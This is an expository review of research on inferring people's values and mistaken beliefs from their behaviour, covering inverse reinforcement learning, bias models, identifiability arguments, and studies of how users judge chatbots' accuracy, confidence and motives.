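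When the learner wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality, its inferences became much worse. In some cases it would have done better to ignore the person's behaviour and keep its initial probabilities.

For example, suppose the owner can send her robot to a nearby box worth 1 point or a distant one that is equally likely to be worth 1 or 4. She never thinks as far ahead as the distant box, so she always chooses the near one. With β at 1, a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality lowers the probability that the distant box is worth 4 from 50% to 9% after one choice, and to less than 1% after two. A learner that correctly models her short-sightedness keeps the probability at 50%, because her choice contains no information about the distant box.

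The learner often did much better when it knew the type of bias, even if it didn't know the strength. It even did better than with the Boltzmann model when it confused two kinds of short-sightedness, a low discount factor and a fixed planning horizon. This is compatible with the result that no standard model tolerates a wrong discount factor, because an approximate model of a bias can be useful without guaranteeing a correct result. Skalse and Abate ask whether a learner with unlimited data is certain to find a reward function with the right optimal policies, while Chan and colleagues measure how much probability the learner gives to the right answer after a few steps.

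Biased behaviour can also be more informative than rational behaviour, but only if the learner has a precise model of the bias. In the random tasks, every bias except loss aversion was more informative at some setting. Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulation with four possible reward functions. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars whatever her reward function was, so the learner still gave the correct one a probability of about 25%, no better than guessing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed, and this raised the probability to about 50%.

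### Predicting from memory

All these simulated people plan, though some plan badly. Nguyen and Gonzalez (2021), in *Theory of Mind From Observation in Cognitive Models and Humans*, instead model an observer who predicts an agent's behaviour from remembered examples. Their model uses instance-based learning, a theory of how people make decisions from experience. Each memory, or instance, consists of a situation, an action and its outcome. Leaving out random noise, the model's main steps are:

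activation = ln Σ (time since each occurrence)^(−0.5)

P(retrieving a memory) ∝ exp(activation / τ)

expected outcome = the average of the remembered outcomes, weighted by these probabilities

Here τ controls how strongly activation affects retrieval. The retrieval formula has the same form as Boltzmann rationality, but it applies to memories instead of options. Mistakes therefore depend on what the observer has seen often or recently, not on how much is at stake.

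Suppose the owner saw her robot cross the rug yesterday and go round it 4, 9 and 16 days ago. The crossing contributes 1 to the sum, and the three detours contribute 0.5 + 0.33 + 0.25 = 1.08. With the default setting for τ, she estimates a 44% chance that it will cross next time, although it crossed only once in four occasions. If she sees no further crossings, her estimate will fall as the memory gets older.

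Nguyen and Gonzalez tested the model on artificial agents moving through grids of 11 × 11 squares. Each grid contained four coloured objects, one of which was much more valuable to the agent than the others. After observing an agent, the model predicted its first move in a new grid and which object it would take. The model predicted the correct object 60% of the time in simple grids but only 35% in complex ones, where a less valuable object was closer to the agent. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

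Nguyen and Gonzalez also had 198 online participants watch 20 runs and then make predictions for six new grids. People's accuracy and the model's did not differ by a statistically significant amount. This is encouraging because the model used default settings and was not fitted to the participants' answers. But people and the model could have the same average accuracy and still make different mistakes. The model also learned from 500 episodes, whereas people saw only 20.

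The study is also evidence against assuming that people can foresee what an agent will do. People often mispredicted a fairly simple agent even after watching it 20 times. This may be partly because the agents sometimes took a nearby object instead of the one they valued most.

In a second experiment, an agent's preferred object changed location while the agent was away. The model correctly predicted that agents that hadn't seen the change would return to the old location, unless the agents moved at random. Nguyen and Gonzalez compared these predictions with the agents' behaviour but not with people's predictions, and they didn't use the model to infer anyone's values from feedback. The model could supply the missing account of how a person forms expectations about an AI system, but it would need to be combined with a model of how the person acts on them.

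### Language models expect people to be rational

Developers who ask a language model to predict what people will do, instead of writing their own model of human reasoning, may still end up assuming that people are too rational. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) compared several models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, with a large dataset of human decisions. When the models simulated or predicted people's choices, their answers were closer to expected value theory, in which people choose the option with the highest average payoff, than to people's actual choices.

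Liu and colleagues also used a second dataset to compare how language models and people interpret other people's decisions. The interpretations were highly correlated, because people also tend to assume that others act rationally. A language model may therefore be better at predicting what an observer will think of someone's choice than at predicting the choice.

This matters for Lang and Forré's proposal to simulate an evaluator with a foundation model, which works only if the simulation reproduces her mistakes.

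The models that Liu and colleagues tested are several generations old. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested language models' own economic and financial decisions in a wide range of experiments. Larger or more advanced models answered more like people in tasks about preferences, but advanced large models often answered rationally in tasks about beliefs. A model's own answers may differ from its predictions about people. If its predictions follow the same pattern, newer models would still be poor at simulating mistaken beliefs, which is what the proposal needs most.

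### Training people to fit the model

Chan and colleagues suggested that people could be trained to demonstrate a task irrationally, since this can be more informative. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, similarly changed how evaluators compare clips so that the comparisons would fit the learner's assumptions.

They worked mainly with two models of how people compare clips. Under the partial return model, people prefer the clip with the higher sum of rewards. Under the regret model, they prefer the one that departs less from the best possible behaviour. Suppose a vehicle loses 1 point for each move and gains 1 for collecting a coin and 50 for reaching its goal. One clip shows it detouring for a coin, and another shows it driving straight towards the goal without getting there. The first clip has the higher partial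 return, while the second has the lower regret.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught all participants the points system, then tried three ways of influencing their comparisons:

- Showing the numbers. Participants saw each clip's partial return (39 people), its regret (43) or neither (42).
- Training. Participants learned to calculate one of the numbers and practised using it, with 10 people in each group and 10 untrained people for comparison.
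- Changing the question. Participants received no extra training, but the wording encouraged them to compare clips in a particular way.

Both showing people the numbers and training them made their answers fit the chosen model significantly better (p < 0.01 for each model). Changing the question had significant effects only for some models in some settings. Showing the numbers isn't practical outside an experiment, because it requires knowing the reward function that the learner is trying to find.

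A better fit didn't always lead to a better reward function. When people had been trained on regret, the learner found a reward function that produced near-optimal behaviour more often than with untrained people. Training on partial return gave comparatively poor results, although the answers fitted the model better. When people had to apply their training to a new game with different rewards, training on partial return still had a significant effect, but training on regret did not. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning another game was too tiring.

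One objection to this approach is that it changes the person to suit the method. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that it changes only how people express their values, not the values themselves. They add that answers from people without this training aren't a pure record of what those people want. In earlier research, annotators sometimes overrode their own judgement when they thought their answers would shape a learning system.

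The reply is convincing when the training only clarifies which question people should answer. If an evaluator doesn't know whether to judge the outcome of a clip or the decisions in it, leaving her to guess doesn't protect her values. The objection is stronger when the training limits what she may consider. Someone who learns to add up points for single steps may leave out a concern that applies only to the whole trajectory, such as whether the robot kept a promise. The experiments can't show whether this happens, because the researchers assigned the values and participants didn't need to consult their own.

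Training also doesn't remove false beliefs about the AI. To judge regret, an evaluator has to know the best thing the AI could have done. These participants had learned the rules by driving the vehicle themselves, but an owner who thinks her robot can't cross the rug would see no regret in a long detour, even if she had learned the calculation well.

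## Telling a mistaken belief from an unusual value

Suppose the supervisor from the two-switch example presses the right-hand switch herself, which leads to the unsafe state. She may have the switches mixed up, she may want the unsafe state, or her hand may have slipped. A helpful robot should explain the wiring in the first case, perhaps do nothing or call somebody in the second, and let her try again in the third.

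Most methods so far gave the learner either the person's beliefs or a short list of possible ones. A learner that knows neither her beliefs nor her values has to infer both from the same press. This raises the question of identifiability, or whether unlimited data of a given kind would single out one explanation.

### One press, three explanations

The natural approach is to give each combination of goal and belief a prior probability and update it with Bayes' rule:

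P(goal, belief | action) ∝ P(goal) × P(belief) × P(action | goal, belief)

*Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) extends this formula to sequences of actions and to beliefs that change as the agent acts. It simplifies the calculation by assuming that the agent's beliefs are always true, which rules out a mistaken belief as an explanation.

Suppose that 10% of people mix up the switches, that 1% want the unsafe state, and that these are independent. Each person values the state she wants at 1 and the other at 0. With β = 2, she has an 88% chance of pressing the switch she thinks leads to the state she wants.

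| Explanation | Prior | After the press, β = 2 | After the press, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip: she knows the wiring and wants safety | 89.1% | 53% | 5% |
| False belief: she has the switches reversed and wants safety | 9.9% | 43% | 87% |
| Odd goal: she knows the wiring and wants the unsafe state | 0.9% | 4% | 8% |

(The remaining possibility, that she has both the false belief and the odd goal and also slipped, stays below 0.1%.)

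A higher β makes slips rarer, so the other two explanations become more likely. But the false belief is 11 times as likely as the odd goal in both columns, as it was before she pressed anything. Someone with the false belief and someone with the odd goal press the right switch equally often, so the press can't distinguish between them. If she presses it again without having seen where it led, a slip becomes very unlikely, but the ratio is still 11 because it comes entirely from the priors.

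A learner that leaves out the false belief and assumes everyone knows the wiring can infer from a single press that she probably wants the unsafe state. It gives this a probability of 60% when β is 5, but only 7% when β is 2. A higher β assumes people are more reliable, which makes the learner more likely to mistake an error for a preference.

### The argument from Armstrong and Mindermann

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that neither more data nor a preference for simple explanations can replace the priors. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all her rationality, biases and false beliefs. An explanation of her behaviour is a pair (p, R) that produces the policy she follows. Their argument has six steps.

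1. Suppose the learner already knows what she would do in every state, and how the environment works. Watching her for longer then adds nothing.
2. Every reward function fits her behaviour, because for any R there is a planner that ignores R and outputs her policy anyway.
3. Researchers usually escape this kind of result by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the explanation.
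4. Some absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. Every explanation has to generate her policy, so none can be much shorter than the policy itself, and a few lines of code turn the policy into an absurd explanation.
5. The opposite of her real values is about as simple as her real values. If R becomes −R and the planner pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives, the two reversals cancel and her behaviour stays the same.
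6. The explanation that people would consider reasonable is probably more complicated than the absurd ones.

In the switch example, step 4 yields three absurd explanations: she cares about nothing and presses the right switch anyway, she wants to press that switch for its own sake, or she wants above all to avoid pressing it and always does what she wants least.

Choosing wrongly could have severe consequences. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues on corrupted rewards. Applied here, it means that whatever an AI does without knowing R, it falls short of the best policy under some reward function by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

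They prove the second step in two lines, and the fourth and fifth follow if the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. They label the sixth a conjecture and argue for it without proving it. One reason they give is that a full account of a person's biases needs a lot of detail. For example, in one experiment, irrelevant numbers influenced how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People in different cultures also disagree about which choices are rational, and people even disagree with their own earlier answers, so a reasonable explanation has to contain information that isn't in the behaviour.

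Even if we reject the sixth step, simplicity isn't enough to identify the reasonable explanation. If that explanation were as short as the absurd ones, the learner couldn't use simplicity to choose between them, and the reversed values from step 5 would remain possible.

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann concede that the true explanation could be the shortest in a suitably chosen language. But a developer would need to know which explanation to favour before choosing that language, so the choice would depend on the same missing assumption.

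Another objection is that people routinely interpret each other and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and what counts as nearly rational. They call these normative assumptions and hold that they cannot be derived from observation alone. They hope that a learner given a few such assumptions could infer the rest from data. The priors of 10% and 1% are assumptions of this kind. They may come from experience with other people, but interpreting those people's behaviour also required normative assumptions.

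### Fewer kinds of irrationality

This argument allows planners to be irrational in any way. A learner might instead assume that people choose well given their beliefs and are wrong only about what their actions do. This assumption excludes most of the absurd planners, but the example of the two switches shows that it still isn't enough to tell a mistaken belief from an unusual value.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys the same problem in economics, where researchers estimate people's preferences and beliefs from their decisions over time. In a task with 10 states and 4 actions, a person's choice probabilities provide 30 independent numbers. Her beliefs about where each action leads involve 360 unknowns, and her rewards and discount factor add more. Economists often get around this by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's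 beliefs match the real probabilities. That makes estimation possible, but researchers who made the same assumption about people's beliefs about a robot would mistake every false belief for a preference.

Even a learner that knows her beliefs and her discount factor γ cannot fully determine her rewards. It can pick any function h that assigns a number to each state, and define

new reward = old reward + γ × (expected h of the next state) − h of the current state

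The new rewards lead to exactly the same behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that this is the only ambiguity left once the transition probabilities and discount factor are fixed. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to much more general states and actions, except for the rewards of actions the person never takes.

The ambiguity is harmless as long as the transition probabilities stay the same. Rawat and Rust point out that two reward functions that explained the old behaviour equally well can predict different actions in a new environment. For a person with false beliefs, the old environment is the one she believes she is in, because the expected value of h depends on where she thinks each action leads. If a robot infers her rewards using the transition probabilities she believes in and then plans with the real ones,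 it has moved to a new environment, even though the physical one is the same.

### Learning beliefs from tasks with known goals

It is much easier to tell a mistaken belief from an unusual value when either the agent's beliefs or its goals are already known. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) uses dogs as an example. We know that dogs want food, so we can infer something about a dog's beliefs from how it behaves around unattended food. With AI agents, researchers are often unsure of both the goals and the beliefs.

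The survey by Rawat and Rust describes a study in which Anderson and colleagues estimated what professional tennis players believe about how serve direction affects their chances of winning a game. They could do this because it is reasonable to assume that a server wants to win, though they also had to restrict the form the beliefs could take.

If researchers know the goal and can vary the situation, they can sometimes measure beliefs quite precisely. In an example from *Math for AI safety* (2026), an agent chooses between two treatments and scores points for curing the patient. Treatment A can work only when a hidden variable is 1, and treatment B only when it is 0. Researchers raise the probability of a 1 and note when the agent changes its choice. If the agent chooses optimally and switches from B to A at 25%, it must estimate that A is three times as likely to cure the patient when the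 variable is 1 as B is when it is 0.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, use known goals to learn people's beliefs about how a machine responds to its controls. They assume Boltzmann choices, but calculate the value of each action from the next states the person expects instead of the real ones. In a set of training tasks with known rewards, their algorithm adjusts these expected states to make the person's actions as probable as possible. It can then use the learned beliefs to interpret the person's actions in tasks with unknown goals.

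Even when a user's target is known, training on only one task can produce a silly answer, because the learner can explain anything she does by assuming she thinks every button takes her straight there. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks with different targets, so that the same beliefs have to explain her actions in all of them. They also tried assuming that she expects only outcomes that some button could really produce, as when she confuses left with down.

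In simulation, the method recovered the beliefs of users whose buttons had been scrambled on a 7 × 7 grid, and became more accurate with more training tasks. It also recovered the belief of a simulated user who ignored inertia. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning failed to learn the rewards of a user with scrambled buttons until it was given the learned beliefs. Another method, which estimated rewards and beliefs together, did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first. Reddy and colleagues say that their method could in principle work with unknown rewards, but that in practice this usually made the beliefs too hard to learn.

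Once a learner knows about a person's false belief, the belief can even help it infer what the person prefers, as can the other biases that Chan and colleagues simulated. For example, an optimist might risk falling into a hole to reach the larger of two rewards, which reveals a preference for that reward. A rational person would keep away from both rewards, so their behaviour would not reveal this preference.

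The human test used *Lunar Lander*, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Twelve people each played 45 rounds with assistance and 45 without. The learner compared 100 random settings of the game's physics to find those under which people's unassisted play made the most sense. It found that they played as if the game ran more slowly than it did. The assistant then calculated where each of the player's actions would have taken the spacecraft in the slower game, and chose the action that would come closest to that result in the real game.

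Assisted players landed successfully more often and crashed less often (p < 0.0001 for both). Their agreement that their intended actions were carried out rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a scale from 1 to 7.

This is good evidence that the fitted model helps players, but weaker evidence that it describes their beliefs. A player who understands the physics but reacts slowly might also play as if the game were slower. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge a related possibility, that people know the real physics but plan with a simplified version because the full calculation is too hard. The assistance also reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30%, which would probably help anyone, and the study did not compare it with an assistant that only slowed the spacecraft. Reddy and colleagues tested whether the learned beliefs make it easier to infer what people value, but only in simulation.

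### Learning the planner itself

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the whole planner from data, without deciding in advance which mistakes people make. Their planner was a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and outputs a policy. To get around the impossibility result, they assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and added one of two further assumptions:

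- the learner knows what the person wants in some of the tasks, and can learn the planner there;
- the person is close to optimal, so the learner can first train the planner to imitate an optimal agent and then adjust it to her behaviour.

They tested both versions on 12 kinds of simulated demonstrator on grids of 14 × 14 squares, with 8,000 demonstrations for each kind. Some were short-sighted or gave in to nearby temptations. Four had false beliefs about how likely a move was to go as planned, either overestimating or underestimating it, with or without Boltzmann noise in their choices. Each score is the share of the available reward that an optimal agent would collect if it acted on the inferred reward function. The last column averages the published scores for the four demonstrators with false beliefs.

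| How the learner models the demonstrator | All 12 kinds | The four with false beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes optimal choices | 67.0% | 67.3% |
| Assumes Boltzmann choices | 79.7% | 80.2% |
| Learns the planner from 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards | 89.5% | 84.8% |
| Learns the planner, starting from an optimal one | 86.4% | 88.5% |
| Learns the planner from scratch, without known rewards | 2.6% | 2.6% |

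The bottom row comes close to demonstrating Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. With neither known rewards nor a starting point, the learner learned almost nothing about what the demonstrators wanted, but it still predicted their actions well. On new maps it predicted 72.4% of the optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with 63.6% for the version that started from an optimal planner. A developer who judged the two by their predictions would have picked the one that was useless for inferring what the demonstrators wanted.

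The learned planners did better on average mainly because they could adapt to noise, which the fixed models could not. For each demonstrator with false beliefs, one of the fixed assumptions did about as well as the better learned planner. But it wasn't always the same assumption, and a developer wouldn't know in advance which to use.

Shah and colleagues were cautious about their results because the neural network plans only approximately. When they replaced it with an exact planner that assumed optimal choices, the score for an optimal demonstrator rose from about 87% to 98.1%. They concluded that approximate planning lowered the score more than learning the biases raised it. That was true for all six demonstrators without noise, where the exact planner beat both learned planners, but not on average, because the exact planner did very badly with most of the noisy demonstrators and scored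 only 71.9% overall.

Assuming that people are close to optimal rules out someone who always does the opposite of what she wants, but it also favours explaining behaviour by an unusual goal rather than a false belief. If the woman wants the unsafe state, she pressed the right switch and made no mistake. Shah and colleagues limited this problem by using many tasks and attaching rewards only to states, so the learner couldn't suppose that a demonstrator enjoyed each move for its own sake.

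Recent attempts to infer beliefs from behaviour still have trouble with false ones. The model in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) predicted whether an agent believed each of 24 items was open or closed. It was right 76.1% of the time, but the agent believed most of the items were open. For the few items the agent wrongly believed were closed, the model's F1 score, which combines the share of these items it found with the share of its guesses that were right, was only 33.3%. The score was 40.4% earlier in training, before a trade-off that improved the model's predictions of goals but made it somewhat less sensitive to false beliefs.

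### Evidence that separates the explanations

Another common remedy is to watch the same person in several environments. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that two environments with sufficiently different transition probabilities determine a person's rewards up to a constant. But the learner has to know what the person believes about both environments. Suppose an electrician swaps the wires, and the woman at the switches again has the wiring backwards. Under either wiring, she will behave exactly like someone who understands it and wants the unsafe state. For games, *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) shows that observing one fixed pair of strategies can leave a player's exact reward undetermined, and aims only for a reward that leads to roughly the same responses.

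Changing only her beliefs, or only her goal, is more useful. The table continues the example with β at 5. In two rows, someone offers her a prize that makes the safe state worth 1 to her and the unsafe state worth 0, whatever she wanted before. In two other rows, someone labels the switches correctly, and she reads and believes the labels.

| After pressing the right switch once, she | Slip | False belief | Odd goal |
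|---|---|---|---|
| does nothing more | 5% | 87% | 8% |
| presses right again, without having seen where it led | under 0.1% | 92% | 8% |
| is offered the prize and presses right | under 0.1% | 99.9% | under 0.1% |
| is offered the prize and presses left | 38% | 4% | 57% |
| sees the labels and presses left | 6% | 94% | under 0.1% |
| sees the labels and presses right | 0.4% | 7% | 93% |

("Slip" means that the first press was a slip.)

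One extra press can now show whether a person has a false belief or an odd goal, which any number of identical presses could not. But the result depends heavily on the new assumptions. If 20% of the people with reversed beliefs ignore the labels, the last row changes to 69% for the false belief and 31% for the odd goal, because a person who doesn't trust the label behaves very much like one who wants the unsafe state.

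The labels depend on the assumption that some factor affects what people expect but not what they want, which economists call an exclusion restriction. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) reports a proof that such a restriction can identify both beliefs and payoffs in games between firms if researchers already have good estimates of the beliefs at two values of that factor. The researchers who proved this found significant evidence that Burger King had biased beliefs. When they assumed unbiased beliefs, they substantially underestimated the effects of competition.

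*Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) models people who decide how much effort to spend gathering information before they choose. In the simplest case, with no unobserved differences between people, a researcher can in principle learn their prior beliefs from their decisions, even if those beliefs are false. But the researcher must first identify the value of every option, and one of those values is only partly identifiable without knowing the beliefs.

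The robot could also ask her where the right switch leads. If people answer this honestly 95% of the time and she says "to safety", the probability of a false belief rises from 87% to 99%. If she says "to the unsafe state", that probability falls to 26%, and the odd goal becomes the most likely explanation at 45%.

An answer is also behaviour, though, and the robot has to assume something about the person's honesty to interpret it. Someone who wants the unsafe state may have a reason to hide it. If everyone with the odd goal says "to safety", then after hearing that answer the robot should consider the false belief only 10.5 times as likely as the odd goal, slightly less than before it asked. Questions are therefore most useful when people have no motive to lie, as is probably the case for most owners talking about a rug.

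### Values that explain other values

A person's other values are also evidence of whether a choice reflects a mistaken belief or an unusual value. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) describes a shopper, Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the can contains it. If an AI knows Ben hates anchovies, it has reason to think he made a mistake.

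His main interest is in values that people never get to show. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but is confident that the cousin wouldn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, because a scorpion threatens things that almost everyone values, such as health. Much of what people want, he argues, they want because they expect it to help with something more basic. He proposes calculating the value of an outcome as

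value = intrinsic value + the sum of its expected effects on other things the person values

Suppose Miriam gives having the flu a value of −10 and believes that a vaccination would lower her risk from 20% to 5%. Being vaccinated is then worth 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 to her, even if she doesn't value it for its own sake. If she believed the vaccine had no effect, being vaccinated would be worth 0 to her.

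This structure can supply better priors for the switches. A learner that knows the supervisor values her health, her job and her colleagues' safety might lower the prior for the odd goal from 1% to 0.1%. The false belief would then be 111 times as likely as the odd goal, rather than 11. The press still doesn't help the learner distinguish the two, but its prior is now based on information about this particular person.

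The proposal is a philosophical argument without experiments, and Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion still applies to it. It relies on the normative, though plausible, assumption that people value a means roughly in proportion to how well they expect it to serve their ends. The proposal also requires knowing what the person expects. If Miriam declines the vaccine, she may not mind the flu, or she may think the vaccine doesn't work.

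A learner that has identified a false belief still has to decide what to do about the value based on it. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of a person who values smoking only because they wrongly believe it hardly affects their health. He asks whether an AI should help them smoke, and leaves the question open.

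## Measuring and simulating what people believe about AI systems

The calculations about the two switches used a made-up figure of 10% for the share of people who confuse them. To apply such a calculation to real people, a developer has to find out how common each belief is. Researchers can ask people what they believe, have them predict or bet on what an AI system will do, or observe when they rely on it.

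### Asking, betting and watching

Suppose a student sees a chatbot's answer to a four-option exam question. A researcher can ask her how likely the answer is to be right. Asking is easy and works for almost any belief, including beliefs about motives. But she may have had no opinion until the researcher asked, and she may say what she thinks the researcher wants to hear.

If a student predicts how a chatbot will do on the next question, a researcher can check her prediction against what happens. Having her bet on it also gives her a reason to think carefully, but an ordinary bet reflects her caution as well as her belief. Someone who dislikes risk may refuse an even bet on an answer that she thinks is 60% likely to be right. To avoid this, the researcher can offer her a choice between a ticket that pays $10 if the answer is right and a ticket that pays $10 with a known probability. If she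 switches to the second ticket once the known probability passes 60%, she thinks the answer is 60% likely to be right, however much she dislikes risk. The drawback is that a student who would normally have copied the answer without thinking now has a considered opinion about it.

Reliance can be observed without asking a person anything, but it depends on her alternatives as well as on what she believes about the chatbot. A student who would otherwise guess, with a 25% chance of being right, should copy the chatbot's answer even if she thinks it has only a 30% chance of being correct. An expert who is 95% sure of her own answer should ignore a chatbot that she considers 90% reliable. The expert therefore relies on the chatbot less than the student does, even though she considers it far more reliable.

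Averages can also mislead. If half of a group thinks the answer is 90% likely to be right and the other half thinks it is 30% likely, the average is 60%, an estimate that nobody in the group holds.

### Generalising from one answer

People usually judge a chatbot from a few tries and then guess what else it can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured these guesses by asking online participants to estimate how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. Participants then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 benchmark tasks in subjects such as law, mathematics and logic. Each participant did this for 15 pairs of questions and received a flat $2.50. The dataset contains 18,972 examples.

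For most randomly chosen pairs, people didn't change their estimate. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained a model to find pairs that would change people's minds, and used more of these as the survey went on. Their fitted model predicted that people would revise their estimate 46% of the time after seeing a wrong answer and 32% of the time after seeing a right one.

Some of this reluctance to update may come from the survey design. Participants have just entered a number and are paid the same whatever they do next, so the easiest choice is to leave it alone. Comparing them with a second group that saw the other answer first and gave only one estimate would show how large this effect is.

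When people did generalise, their predictions were sometimes wrong. For example, seeing Llama 2 70B correctly track who was playing which position in a football match made people more confident that it would answer an almost identical question correctly, but it got that question wrong.

The paper's most striking claim is that more capable models can do worse when mistakes are costly, because people overestimate where they will succeed. The evidence is a score that compares people's beliefs with the model's answers:

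score = average of [y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)] / average of [y + α × (1 − y)]

Here y is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, b is the probability people assign to its being right, and α is the weight of wrong answers relative to right ones. An α of 1 represents a user who relies on the model whenever she thinks it is more than 50% likely to be right, and an α of 99 represents one who requires 99%. With α at 1, GPT-4 had the best score of eight models (0.569, compared with 0.466 for the much smaller Alpaca 7B). With α at 99, it had the worst (0.379, compared with 0.392 for Alpaca).

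This evidence is weaker than it sounds. With α at 99, the score depends almost entirely on b for the questions that the model gets wrong. People gave a little over 60% to the wrong answers of both GPT-4 and Alpaca, and the small difference between the two rests on 500 pairs of questions per model. These beliefs were predictions from the fitted model rather than new answers from people. Because the score is divided by the weight of a model's own errors, making fewer errors does not improve it. The result suggests that people were no better at foreseeing GPT-4's mistakes than Alpaca's, but a cautious user could still be better off with GPT-4.

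### Confidence and explanations

People can also misjudge an answer they are reading. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues compared a model's confidence in its answers with users' confidence in them. They calculated the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible responses, which users don't normally see. In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

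The table shows how well each kind of confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Each figure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model and type of question | Model's confidence | Users' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
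| GPT-4o mini, short answer | 0.781 | 0.592 |

Users also overestimated how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions. The choice of questions may partly explain this, because Steyvers and colleagues included many on which the models had low confidence, and the models answered only 50% to 63% of each set correctly. Someone who knew how well a model does on ordinary questions would have overestimated its accuracy on these. But the choice of questions can't explain the figures in the table, because raising every estimate by the same amount would not change them.

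In the second experiment, 179 people saw explanations that varied in length and in how much confidence they expressed. People trusted long explanations more than short ones, but the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They also responded strongly to phrases such as "I am not sure". When the researchers kept only the ratings in which the wording matched the model's own confidence, users' confidence was more accurate.

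On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answers, which matched the model's 82% of the time. When the answers differed, participants were right 33% of the time and the model 39%. Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved participants' beliefs about the model but didn't make their answers more accurate, probably because most of them knew too little about the subjects. A user who realises that answer C is doubtful still has to choose among A, B and D. If the researchers had measured only how well people used the model, they would have missed the improvement in beliefs.

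Better wording also helps only to the extent that the model's confidence is accurate. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study of newer commercial models, found that they were overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. A user who learned to match such a model's confidence would therefore still trust it too much on hard questions.

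### Beliefs about motives

A motive is harder to measure than accuracy because there may be no correct answer to compare people's beliefs with. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (2023), Pataranutaporn, Liu, Finn and their co-authors therefore tried to change people's beliefs about a chatbot's motives and measured the effect. They randomly gave 310 people one of three descriptions of a chatbot for mental health support. According to Scientific American's *The Assumptions You Bring into Conversation with an AI Bot*, people were told that the chatbot was an ordinary text-completion program without motives, that it had been trained to have empathy, or that it was manipulative and would act nice merely to sell a service. About half of the participants then talked to a chatbot based on GPT-3, and the others talked to ELIZA,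 a simple rule-based program from the 1960s.

Afterwards they rated the chatbot on scales from 1 to 7. The supplementary data for the same paper give these averages:

| Chatbot and rating | Told it had no motives | Told it was manipulative | Told it was caring | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, trustworthy | 4.59 | 3.81 | 5.13 | 0.0005 |
| GPT-3, effective advice | 3.65 | 3.58 | 4.52 | 0.019 |
| ELIZA, trustworthy | 1.88 | 2.02 | 1.83 | 0.78 |

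With GPT-3, trust differed by 1.32 points, or about 0.8 standard deviations, between the caring and manipulative descriptions. This is a large effect for a short description, but it disappeared with ELIZA, which everyone found unconvincing.

According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 88% of participants told that the chatbot was caring believed it, as did 79% of those told that it had no motives, but only 44% of those told that it was manipulative. The figures come from a question asked after the conversation, which offered four answers: no motive, caring motives, manipulative or malicious motives, and "other". Someone who had never wondered about the chatbot's motives still had to choose an answer, and the researchers had suggested one half an hour earlier. The 88% may therefore include people who were only repeating what they had been told.

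When the researchers grouped GPT-3's users by the motive they chose for it at the end, the difference in trust was much larger (5.17 for caring, 2.38 for manipulative). But the researchers didn't assign people to these groups at random, so a bad conversation could have made someone both distrust the chatbot and call it manipulative.

The same problem affects the study's claim of a feedback loop, in which people who expect a caring chatbot talk to it more warmly and get warmer replies. When users ended up considering GPT-3 manipulative, both their messages and the chatbot's replies had become more negative. The messages of users who considered it caring showed no significant trend, and the chatbot's replies to them became significantly more positive on only one of two measures. All these trends were weak.

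People who had heard the same description of the same chatbot also varied widely in how much they trusted it. Among those told that GPT-3 had no motives, trust ratings had a standard deviation of 1.96 points, more than the difference between the caring and manipulative groups. An AI system that assumed its user held the average belief would often be far off.

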